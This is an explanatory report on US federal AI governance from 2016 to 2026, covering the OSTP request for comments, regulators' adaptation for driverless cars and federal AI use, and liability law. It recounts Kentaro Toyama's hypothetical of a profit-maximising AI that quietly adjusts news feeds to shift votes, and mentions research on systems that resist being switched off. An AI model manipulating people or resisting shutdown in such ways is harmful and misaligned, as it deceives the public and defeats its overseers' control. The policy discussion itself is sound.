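# The legal and governance implications of artificial intelligence as a question for US federal policy, 2016 to 2026

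## What the White House asked in 2016 and what it was told

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises legal and governance questions, such as which existing laws cover an AI system, who pays when one causes harm, and whether a company should need permission to build or sell one, and from whom. In the United States, several bodies share responsibility for answering them. Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies write regulations, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a statute. Each state has its own legislature and courts. The president can direct the agencies by executive order, which needs no vote in Congress and which a later president can revoke.

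The "legal and governance implications" of AI became a formal question in federal policy in June 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, listed them first among eleven topics for public comment. Most people's idea of AI that summer came from the game of Go and self-driving cars. AlphaGo, a program built by the Google company DeepMind, had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and test cars from X, a laboratory under the same parent company, had driven themselves more than 1.7 million miles on public roads. Some criminal courts were already using software to score how likely a defendant was to offend again.

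### The request

A request for information, or RFI, is among the mildest tools a federal agency has. The agency publishes questions, usually in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may answer. To make a regulation, an agency generally has to publish a draft, take comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can throw out the rule if the agency skips a step. These requirements don't apply to an RFI, which creates no rule and binds nobody, including the agency. It shows officials who cares about a subject and why, and gives them a record they can cite later.

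White House OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was open for 25 days, from 27 June to 22 July. OSTP would not consider responses over 2,000 words, asked people to number the topics they were answering, and said it would not pay them for responding. The request's stated aim was to recommend directions for research and to identify challenges and opportunities in the field. Most of the listed topics follow from that aim, such as research gaps, university training, data sets and incentive prizes, and only Topic 1 mentions law.

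The first four topics matched four public workshops that OSTP was co-hosting that year, on law and governance, AI for public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Topic 1 essentially repeated a workshop title. OSTP did not define the topic or turn it into a question, and it named no law, agency or kind of harm. It had also set up a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, to follow progress in AI. OSTP wrote that the workshops and the subcommittee's work might feed into a public report.

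OSTP published the answers on 6 September. Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials who announced the release on the White House blog, counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profits and industry. There were fewer respondents than responses, because the compilation, White House OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), prints two submissions twice and gives one man three entries for three short remarks. One entry in the compilation was submitted under the name Master Yoda of the Jedi Order, and another is a question about where to send documents.

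### What people took the question to mean

Many respondents wrote about who would be to blame when AI causes harm. Ernie Feiteira of the insurer Liberty Mutual asked who is responsible when an AI school bus has an accident. Arterys, a medical imaging company, listed who might be responsible for a harmful misdiagnosis: the company that developed the algorithm, the agency that cleared it, the doctor who signed off on the result, or the patient who consented to its use. Courts decide whether a driver was careless by considering what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Tim Dibble, who gave no affiliation, pointed out that no person has a machine's sensors or reaction time, and asked whether the law would need a different standard.

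Dibble also asked when an AI becomes entitled to legal status, given that corporations already have it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, firmly opposed giving AI rights. It argued that doing so would empower whoever was behind the AI, set dangerous precedents about accountability, and displace the rights of natural persons. The institute had in mind a draft European plan to treat robots as "electronic persons".

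Others wrote about different subjects altogether. GoodAI, a company in Prague, suggested that governments invest in general AI and, if necessary, distribute the proceeds as a basic income. Kiana Shurkin wanted to use the algorithms behind targeted advertising to poll citizens on issues their representatives were considering. Edward Lowry thought a better-designed computer language would make legal documents simpler and more precise. Skymind, a machine-learning company, took "governance" to mean primarily the running of cities and explained how neural networks could flag a failing system before it broke down.

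NVIDIA and OpenAI both had a good deal at stake, but neither addressed the legal and governance implications of AI. NVIDIA, whose chips trained most of the new systems, wrote about research, data and its own training courses. OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, wrote about safety research, the jobs it expected AI to destroy, and visas for foreign researchers.

### Leave the law as it is

SapientX, a maker of conversational software, gave the shortest substantive answer. It wrote that existing laws on illegal uses of software and the internet were fine and applied to AI too.

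The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, made the fuller case, though it did not file it under Topic 1. The Chamber argued that existing laws and regulators already covered AI on privacy, security, safety and ethics, and that the policy questions were not so different from those raised by earlier technologies. It added that the field was young and that popular misconceptions made reckless rules more likely. Expert agencies should therefore set standards, each in its own area, and industry-backed best practices should cover much of the rest; "broad, overarching regulation" would be a mistake. The Chamber conceded that there had been numerous reports of discrimination by machine-learning systems. It attributed them to biased data that humans had supplied, and proposed better data and perhaps more diverse teams of engineers as the remedy. This account may well explain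 where the bias comes from, but not what a rejected applicant can do about it.

Several policy groups made similar arguments. Engine, which represents startups, told OSTP that existing law already governed AI. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, wanted any new rule to pass a test before an agency could adopt it. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued for what it calls "permissionless innovation", which lets people try out a new technology by default and uses the law to deal with harms as they arise. The opposite default, precaution, requires developers to show that a product is safe before releasing it. Which default is better depends a great deal on whether the harms are small and slow enough to correct afterwards, and the two camps in the 2016 record mostly assumed different answers.

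The Chamber had an unexpected ally in Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread worry about machines that outgrow human control. He wrote that regulating AI because of such worries would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since current systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society on that scale and might not be for decades. He asked instead for money for research on problems such as how to build a system that does not resist being switched off. His position was narrower than the Chamber's because he was writing only about long-term risks. His argument also rests on how weak the systems of 2016 were, so it lapses as they get stronger, while the Chamber's claim that existing law already covers AI does not depend on how powerful the systems are.

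### Adapt what exists

A larger group thought the existing framework was sound but needed work to fit AI. Boeing gave the example of a pilot with a failing memory who receives an artificial hippocampus, a brain implant that stores and retrieves information, and begins to rely on it for flight data. The Food and Drug Administration would probably regulate the device and the Federal Aviation Administration the flying, but neither agency alone would examine the combination. Boeing wanted the existing rules on aviation, road safety, workplaces and medical products extended, then harmonised among the agencies and with other countries. It did not ask for a new AI regulator.

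Elsewhere in the same filing, Boeing called a system that learns "effectively untestable", meaning that no test can prove it will never do something wrong. Testers can only gather statistics on how it is likely to behave. Boeing concluded that AI should be licensed, as a human driver is, rather than certified like a machine part. It also wanted certain classes of drone to carry a separate, tamper-proof supervisor that shuts the system down when it misbehaves, and cited a Fire Scout drone that went astray over Washington in 2010 when its control measures failed.

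The American College of Radiology, which represents over 35,000 radiologists and related specialists, asked agencies for guidance on patient consent when developers build algorithms from health records and scans. It warned that doctors faced new and uncertain legal risks that might deter them from using AI. For safety, it proposed combining regulatory oversight with validation or certification of algorithms by professional associations.

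System AI, a small developer, complained that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, did not suit machine learning, which may need to follow identifiable patients over time. It wanted the rules updated to balance privacy against that need. It also wanted consumers to have the right to demand correction when a system misclassifies them, for instance by putting them on a no-fly list. Sonia Miller, a lawyer, said that tort, product liability, employment and agency law would need another look. Most of those who wanted the law adapted were worried about uncertainty, because they expected courts and agencies to apply old law to AI but could not tell how.

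### Make new rules

CloudMinds, which ran robots from remote computers, drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. It argued that law cannot deal with the uses of AI one by one because nobody can foresee them all, and that constant human supervision of each application would stop the technology from developing. It proposed instead to govern the principles by which a system makes decisions, including when it must call in a human. An outside body could certify or monitor AI "engines" against those principles, and the private sector could run the scheme in cooperation with the government. CloudMinds did not write the principles themselves, which is the hard part of the proposal.

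Skymind, which had read *ProPublica*'s reporting on bias in criminal risk scores, demanded transparency for every algorithm that filters and interprets data for the courts and the police. It wanted transparency because it expected better algorithms and bigger data sets to make "pre-crime units" possible, not because it opposed the technology.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison proposed extending that duty to all advanced AI. Hibbard reasoned that free online services make money by persuading their users on behalf of paying clients, and that systems that hold intimate conversations with hundreds of millions of people will learn to persuade them very subtly. Hibbard therefore argued that people should know what such a system is for and how it works. Enforcement would be difficult because anyone might run a system in secret, so Hibbard suggested looking for its use of electricity,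 chips and network bandwidth, which the operator could not hide.

Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan ignored the numbered topics and submitted the most developed scenario. He imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI is told to maximise profit. The system finds that profits are 0.6% higher under presidents of one party, and that people who lean towards the other party become slightly more likely to switch their vote when they see 30% more posts from friends affiliated with the first. It then adjusts the feeds in five swing states. Toyama wrote that only the machine's autonomy was fictional, since an executive could order each step in 2016.

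Toyama drew six principles from this. Regulation should cover all computing systems, because AI cannot be clearly separated from other computing. A legal person should always be responsible for what a system does. The strictest rules should apply to "active" systems, those that affect the world other than by supplying information. Riskier classes should need licences, training and government oversight. Some systems should have to log their decisions and reasoning, like an aircraft's black box. And legislators would have to decide how much manipulation of people to allow, which Toyama admitted would mean rethinking the First Amendment.

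Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of MIT argued for a different condition, that nobody should deploy an autonomous agent that can affect another's welfare unless it can give a coherent account of its reasons. An opponent had to be able to challenge that account in an adversarial proceeding. They noted that the most effective methods at the time, including deep learning, did not provide such an account. If it had become law, their condition would have kept much of the next decade's AI off the market.

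DeepMind was vaguer about domestic policy, writing that innovation in AI should come with innovation in governance. Its example was the independent reviewers it had appointed to examine its work with Britain's National Health Service four times a year. It was bolder on international policy, backing a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

### Was there a consensus?

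In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council issued the promised report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the council, the "general consensus" of those who answered the RFI was that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. The council added that commenters considered the goals and structure of existing regulation sufficient and wanted it adapted where necessary. The council's own policy took the same position.

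The footnote to that sentence cites a blog post by Felten and Lyons. They give the number of responses, thank the respondents, link to the full set and refer readers to a longer Medium post about the initiative. They do not describe what the commenters favoured.

Of the first 103 responses in the White House OSTP compilation, 22 address Topic 1, citing it by number or name. As a rough check, the table sorts these 22 by what each respondent wanted the law to do.

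| Position under Topic 1 | Responses | Entry numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | 1 | 28 |
| Adapt or clarify existing law | 7 | 16, 32, 70, 73, 85, 94, 102 |
| Add a new rule or requirement | 6 | 1, 5, 24, 35, 81, 96 |
| No clear position on regulation | 8 | 27, 30, 49, 77, 79, 82, 95, 101 |

The line between adapting law and adding to it is a matter of judgement. CloudMinds wrote of "enhancing" existing systems, and a computer scientist in Texas (entry 24) asked only for clear laws on accountability when a software agent does something wrong. If those two were moved up a row, the split would become nine to four. The other 58 entries, which begin with X's, could shift the proportions again. In this sample, between eight and ten of the fourteen people with a view were content with existing law or wanted it adapted, a majority that supports the second half of the council's summary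 fairly well.

The first half of the council's claim has weaker support. Among these 103 entries, the Chamber explicitly rejected broad regulation, and Bostrom rejected it for one class of risk. Most of the others did not discuss it, which is weak evidence of a consensus. Toyama, by contrast, wanted licences, and Hibbard wanted universal transparency. William Branch, a software engineer at the contractor Leidos writing in a personal capacity, wanted a legally required off switch and independent vetting of the kind Underwriters Laboratories gives to appliances. The claim could still be true as the council worded it, because a person could want open algorithms in the courtroom, as Skymind did, and also think that regulating AI research in general was a bad idea.

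Sorting by topic also misses people who raised legal problems under other headings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, skipped Topic 1 and raised its concern about algorithmic bias elsewhere. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University, complained that OSTP had left ethics out of its notice, and listed opaque bias in policing, lending, housing and employment among the problems that needed immediate attention. Anyone who read only the "legal and governance" answers would have found little about discrimination, which soon became one of the main subjects of AI law.

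Researchers at Mercatus reviewed the same record in 2017 and came away with a different impression from the council's, finding many calls for precautionary intervention. They would have welcomed a consensus against regulation, which gives their finding some weight, although a group that campaigns against precaution also has reason to notice it everywhere. Ed Felten, a senior OSTP official who co-wrote the blog post, had said in May 2016, a month before the request went out, that broad regulation of AI was far off. He therefore already held the view that officials reported in October, though this doesn't show that they ignored what they read.

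### How the question changed

In 2018 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, led a petition for a new round of public comment on AI policy. OSTP sought comment again in May 2023, under President Biden, with more specific questions than in 2016. It asked which measures, including regulations and standards, would protect people's rights and safety, and who should put them in place.

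In February 2025, under President Trump, the government asked for priorities for a national AI Action Plan. Its stated concern this time was to keep American dominance in AI and to spare private companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. That autumn OSTP published a narrower request, asking which federal rules hinder the development or use of AI. System AI's 2016 complaint about HIPAA would have fit that request.

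## How existing regulators were told to adapt to AI

The National Science and Technology Council answered the comments of 2016 in one paragraph of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It told policymakers that, for products that contain AI, such as cars and aircraft, they should weigh the risks that adding AI may reduce against those it may increase. If a risk falls under existing regulations, they should first ask whether those regulations already deal with it, and adapt them if they don't. Where a new requirement would raise the cost of compliance or delay a useful product, they should look for ways to lower that cost without making people less safe or markets less fair.

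AI removes some risks and adds others. The software in a self-driving car never gets drunk or tired, but it may misread a scene that any human driver would understand. Federal standards require windshield wipers because a driver has to see the road. If a car has no steering wheel and nobody in it is driving, a regulator can drop that requirement with little or no loss of safety. The standard for brakes has to stay, but the parts that assume a person at the controls have to be rewritten.

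The rule works only if existing regulation covers the risk. The council did not say what to do about a risk that no agency is responsible for, such as Kentaro Toyama's example of a social media company that shifts votes. No federal agency inspects news feeds the way one inspects cars, so a regulator following the rule would have nothing to adapt. General-purpose models, which belong to no single industry, later raised the same problem on a larger scale.

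### Experts and data

An agency can't judge whether an old regulation is adequate if nobody there understands the new system. The council therefore wanted enough senior technical experts to take part when agencies set policy (Recommendation 5). It also told agencies to use every hiring and staff-exchange scheme available to them (Recommendation 6). One such scheme lends people between the federal government and universities, states and other bodies. Agencies can get experts on loan more easily than permanent ones, but only temporarily.

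Regulators also need to know how the systems perform. In 2016, commercial aviation had ways to share incident data across the industry, but the car industry had nothing comparable. Companies and police reported fatal crashes, and states and cities collected other safety data in their own ways, if at all. Recommendation 7 asked the Department of Transportation to work with industry and researchers to increase data sharing.

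### How many miles prove a car safe?

The council put the death rate on US roads at about one for every 100 million vehicle miles. A rate that low makes it very hard to show that a driverless car matches it.

Suppose a driverless fleet covers *n* miles and nobody dies. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the expected number of deaths would be *n* divided by 100 million. Treating deaths as rare, independent events, the probability of seeing none is

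e^(−n / 100,000,000)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, *n* has to be large enough to bring this probability down to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *n* has to be about 300 million miles. More generally, after *n* miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three."

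A clean record over a shorter distance proves little. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as dangerous a 14% chance. To reach the required distance, the test cars from X would have had to repeat their 1.7 million miles more than 170 times. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the fleet drives on a typical mix of roads and that its software stays the same. A developer that starts on easy streets and updates its software every few weeks violates both assumptions.

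Near misses help because they are much more common than deaths. If human drivers had a certain kind of near miss once every million miles, a fleet could pass the same test by driving 3 million miles without one. Sharing the records also helps with training, since a machine-learning system is more likely to handle a situation correctly if its training data include a similar one. One company could then train its cars on another company's unusual encounter at a junction. But near misses may be a poor guide to deaths, because software might have very few near misses of the human kind and still kill people in ways that human drivers don't. A good baseline also requires consistent records of how often human drivers nearly crash.

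The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2025. Waiting for certainty about driverless cars would lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers, while approving them early would do so if they are more dangerous. Under the council's rule, regulators should weigh these risks, but collecting the evidence to do so takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

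### Guidance first, then crash reports

Two agencies within the Department of Transportation had already started adapting their rules when the council reported. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small drones, which took effect on 29 August 2016, allowed widespread commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, at 400 feet or lower, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as experience and data showed how to do so safely. In Recommendation 8, the council asked the government to invest in an automated air traffic system that could handle larger volumes of traffic, with autonomous and piloted aircraft flying together.

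The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 20 September 2016 was guidance, not a binding rule. It set out a 15-point safety assessment for developers and a model policy for states. It also reviewed the existing powers of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to interpret its safety standards flexibly, exempt a limited number of unusual vehicles from them, and recall unsafe vehicles. Finally, it discussed new powers that NHTSA might ask for. Recommendation 9 called on the Department of Transportation to keep developing this framework.

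NHTSA did not require manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes until June 2021, when it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order covered cars that drive themselves and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, such as systems that hold a car in its lane while a person remains responsible for driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served the order on 108 companies and gave them 24 hours to report some crashes. Before the order, NHTSA heard of such crashes haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

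NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second took effect on 15 May 2023 and added a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third has applied since 16 June 2025. It ended duplicate crash reports, monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and reports of some types of crash that NHTSA had seldom followed up. The agency is now drafting a proposal to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

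Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its contacts with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The order has therefore been useful for finding defects, but it is much less useful for the 300-million-mile question. NHTSA published the 517 crashes without the number of miles driven, so its figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate, and the order does not cover near misses. Comparisons with earlier years are also uncertain, because companies sometimes reported the wrong type of system and NHTSA is still correcting the records.

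### Cars with no driver's seat

Federal vehicle safety standards were written when every car had a driver, so a carmaker that wants to leave out the steering wheel and pedals can face requirements that make no sense for its design. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, without prior government approval, and NHTSA can act afterwards if they were wrong.

In 2026 NHTSA proposed several changes to its vehicle standards to accommodate automated driving. In March it proposed to exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from the standards on wipers and defrosters, and from the requirement to display which gear the car is in. In April it addressed the rule that the tyre placard go on the driver's side, which such a car may not have. A proposal on brakes followed in June. Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, described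 an October proposal to standardise lights that signal that the car is driving itself. None of these changes was in force by early December. On 3 December the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, expected final rules soon.

Until then, the usual way around a standard is an exemption. One of the legal grounds is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply, which again has to be proved. To deal with this, NHTSA now attaches an operating authorisation that fits what the system can do at the time, and the agency can widen or change it later. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced an exemption in July 2026 that lets Zoox, a robotaxi company, deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. If all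 5,000 eventually drove 60,000 miles a year each, they would cover 300 million miles in a year, and that driving, with passengers aboard and other people on the road, would help supply the evidence of their safety.

IT之家 reported that Tesla had certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry in September, the same week Tesla began carrying passengers in the car in Austin. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, and the outlet knew of no developments since. Meanwhile, Tesla had started a service in Dallas and planned another in Miami.

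There is no federal standard yet for testing whether automated driving software can drive. States license human drivers and NHTSA regulates vehicles, but an automated driving system is equipment that does the driver's job. NHTSA can act on bad driving to some extent, because a traffic violation by an automated car may be evidence of a defect, but it can do so only after the violation. In March 2026 it began work on performance requirements, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. Writing the requirements is slow because US law requires a safety standard to be objective enough for a manufacturer to test its own vehicle against it. In June the United States also voted for a United Nations regulation under which a manufacturer must document its case that its system is safe and monitor the system after release.

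The department's current policy is a national strategy issued on 3 September 2026. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, explains that it replaces the department's earlier policy statements back to 2016, creates no binding obligations, and does not change the division between federal and state powers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked for more in a letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quoted in July: a voluntary pilot programme with the power to override state laws, along with mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. The data-sharing proposal is close to Recommendation 7, made ten years earlier. Overall, regulators have made more progress in removing unnecessary rules for driverless cars than in writing the new rules that are needed.

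### From one industry to all of them

In November 2020, in the last months of the first Trump administration, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies general guidance on regulating AI outside the government. OMB is the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Its memorandum, M-21-06, covered regulation, alternatives to regulation, and ways to reduce barriers to developing and adopting AI. It thus extended the existing-law approach to regulators in every field and gave prominence to the council's concern about compliance costs. M-21-06 created no AI regulator, so no agency was clearly responsible for risks outside every agency's field.

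In April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought still referred agencies to M-21-06 for advice on regulating private AI. The reference appears in a footnote to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, a memorandum about agencies' own use of AI.

### When the government is the user

The council took up this subject in 2016 because of *ProPublica*'s reporting on apparent racial bias in the commercial risk scores that some judges used. The US Chamber of Commerce had blamed such problems on biased data, but the council gave an example, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, that does not depend on biased data. A model built to detect false names may learn to treat unique first names as suspicious. If a small ethnic group uses different first names from the majority, more of its names will be unique, and the model will wrongly flag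 more of its members. Somebody has to test the results because this can happen even when the data represent the population perfectly and the developers have the best intentions.

Recommendation 16 was therefore that federal agencies should take extra care to ensure, based on evidence, that AI systems used in consequential decisions about individuals are effective and fair. This would not have covered most of the courts in the dispute, because they are state courts. Recommendation 17 was meant to reach them through federal grants. Agencies that fund such systems through grants to state and local governments should review the grant terms to ensure that the systems are sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence.

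In 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) turned the first of these ideas into requirements by setting minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. M-25-21 replaced it a year later under President Trump. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that the new memorandum merged the separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" classes into one, "high-impact" AI. M-25-21 shifted the emphasis firmly to faster adoption but kept the basic method of setting minimum practices.

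AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. Vought listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits, federal hiring, and risk scores for bail, sentencing or parole. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must have access to human review and a chance to appeal. The agency must also let users and the public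 give feedback.

Agencies can avoid the required practices in several ways. An agency can decide that a score is only one factor among many and so not a principal basis for the decision, although for the listed uses an official has to put this in writing. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the practices then apply only where practicable. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That phrase is broad, and the officer who applies it is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. However, the officer cannot delegate the decision, and has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. The agency also has to publish a summary of the reasons.

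Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The public can only partly check compliance. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and most agencies also publish compliance plans and summaries of waivers. M-25-21 does not require them to publish the tests or impact assessments, the evidence that Recommendation 16 was about, so an agency could publish everything required and still use a system that treats people unfairly.

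Memorandum M-25-21 also does not cover the courts where the argument began. It applies to the executive branch and to AI that others use on an agency's behalf. The Justice Department would have to follow it when scoring federal prisoners, but a county judge who consults a commercial risk score would not, and a federal grant for the software would probably make no difference. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person with a bad score has to rely on the agency's appeals process or on other law. It is more secure than most White House policies because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such a memorandum. A later administration can rewrite the practices, as Vought did, but would need Congress to remove the requirement to have a memorandum.

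## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Regulators write safety rules to prevent harm, but someone an AI system has already hurt usually has to sue. Their chance of getting any money depends on the rules of liability, the legal duty to compensate others for harm. In the United States, those rules come mostly from the states.

The most general kind of claim is negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, and courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a wrongly assembled airbag. A design defect affects every unit, such as a fuel tank that bursts in minor collisions, and in many states the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable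 alternative design would have prevented the harm. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they had no reason to know about. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, but a trial over design or warnings tends to be much more like a negligence trial.

State judges built up these rules case by case, and state legislatures have amended them. There is no general federal law of accidents, so a federal court hearing a suit between citizens of different states applies state law. Congress could create a federal claim that injured people could bring anywhere in the country. It could grant immunity, as it did in 1996 for websites sued over what their users post. It could also displace state law with federal law, which is called preemption.

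Preemption can bar more lawsuits than a statute's wording suggests. The federal vehicle safety statute expressly preserved ordinary liability claims, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag, because the federal standard was meant to let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Federal standards for automated driving could limit lawsuits in the same way.

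### Where AI fits badly

Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so manufacturing defects are rare. A plaintiff will usually have to argue that the design was defective, but developers choose the data and the training method without writing the harmful behaviour, which results from training. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in 2016 that even a system's developers may not understand it well enough to prevent unintended outcomes. An injured person who has to propose a better design is in a much weaker position, because they need the company's records and an expert who can interpret them.

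Unpredictability is a weaker defence than it sounds. In a negligence case, the company need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact accident. If anything, a company has more reason to be careful when it releases a system knowing that it can't predict what the system will do.

Blame is also hard to divide. One company may train a model, another may build a medical app on it, and a hospital may buy the app for its doctors. Courts can split fault among defendants, but someone first has to determine where the error arose, and the companies may be the only ones with the evidence.

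It is also doubtful whether software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not liable under product liability law. The judges suggested that software might count as a product when it fails to do what it was designed for. A chatbot is software that produces text, so it resembles both a book and the software the judges described.

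### One crash, four rules

Suppose Ana is speeding when a robotaxi turns across her path, and her losses come to $200,000. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to Ana, 50% to the company that developed the driving software and 20% to the company that operates the taxi.

Under comparative fault, the court reduces Ana's award by her share of the fault, so she can recover $140,000. Most states use some version of this rule, but many deny any award to a plaintiff whose share is too large. A few still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the plaintiff defeats the claim. The table shows what Ana could recover if the jury assigned her different shares.

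| Rule | Ana 30% at fault | Ana 50% at fault | Ana 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $140,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| No award above 50% | $140,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| No award at 50% or above | $140,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Now suppose Ana is 30% at fault in a comparative-fault state and the software developer has no money. If each defendant owes only its share, she gets $40,000 from the operator. If the defendants are jointly liable, she can collect the full $140,000 from the operator, which then has to try to recover the other $100,000 from the insolvent developer.

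In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal 2019 crash involving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. It assigned 33% to Tesla and the rest to the driver. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

### The case for waiting

In *Which Policies Will Foster the Growth of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016), its response to the White House, the American Action Forum argued that it was too soon to decide which liability rules should apply to AI, and that courts would do much of the work of discovering them. Its main example was car crashes. It expected courts to shift the burden towards human drivers if driverless cars proved safe. That may well happen, but a fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers still causes some crashes,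 so a good overall record doesn't settle who caused a particular one.

The think tank also doubted that product liability was worth its cost. According to its filing, the available evidence did not show that different product liability rules measurably changed how often accidents happened, and legal fees consumed much of the money meant for victims. It suggested limited liability as one way to encourage experiments.

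The filing cites no study for its claim about accidents, but the claim has serious academic support. In a 2010 *Harvard Law Review* article, the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed the research. They found only a few statistical studies, covering products such as small aircraft and cars, and no good evidence in them that liability had made the products safer. They also estimated that each dollar paid to a victim cost about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that the evidence was too limited to support such a conclusion, and that compensating people for wrongs is itself a purpose of the law.

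The effect of liability is hard to measure because nearly every manufacturer in the country faces it, so there are few without it to use for comparison. Polinsky and Shavell's argument was also limited to widely sold products whose makers already have strong reasons to be careful, because regulators watch them and bad safety records drive customers away. The argument therefore applies better to cars than to chatbots, which have no equivalent of the federal vehicle safety agency.

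Others at the time did propose liability rules. At the White House workshop in Seattle in May 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it far too early to regulate AI but insisted that people remain responsible for it. MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) quotes him as saying, "'My robot did it' is not an excuse." Several academics there supported treating those who collect big data and use AI as "information fiduciaries", with legal duties of good faith and trustworthiness. They might then be held responsible for training a system on poor data. These duties could help a customer whose data a company holds, but probably not a pedestrian hit by the company's car, because the pedestrian hasn't entrusted the company with anything.

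Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, published a more detailed scheme in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016. He wanted Congress to create an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary. Anyone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies behind an uncertified system would be liable without proof of negligence, and a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. The scheme's weak point is certification, because the agency would need a reliable way to test for safety.

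David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in 2014 that existing product liability law could handle most crashes of driverless cars, since some person or company would usually be at fault. For crashes that nobody can explain, he proposed that the manufacturer pay without proof of a defect, because it can spread the cost across all its customers. Courts could also treat the companies that built the car as a common enterprise, so that the victim would not have to find out which of them made the mistake.

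None of the council's 23 recommendations concerns liability. The council discussed accountability mainly in terms of testing, transparency and ethical training. It may have thought state law was not its business, but the practical effect was to leave liability to the courts, as the American Action Forum preferred.

### What the courts have done

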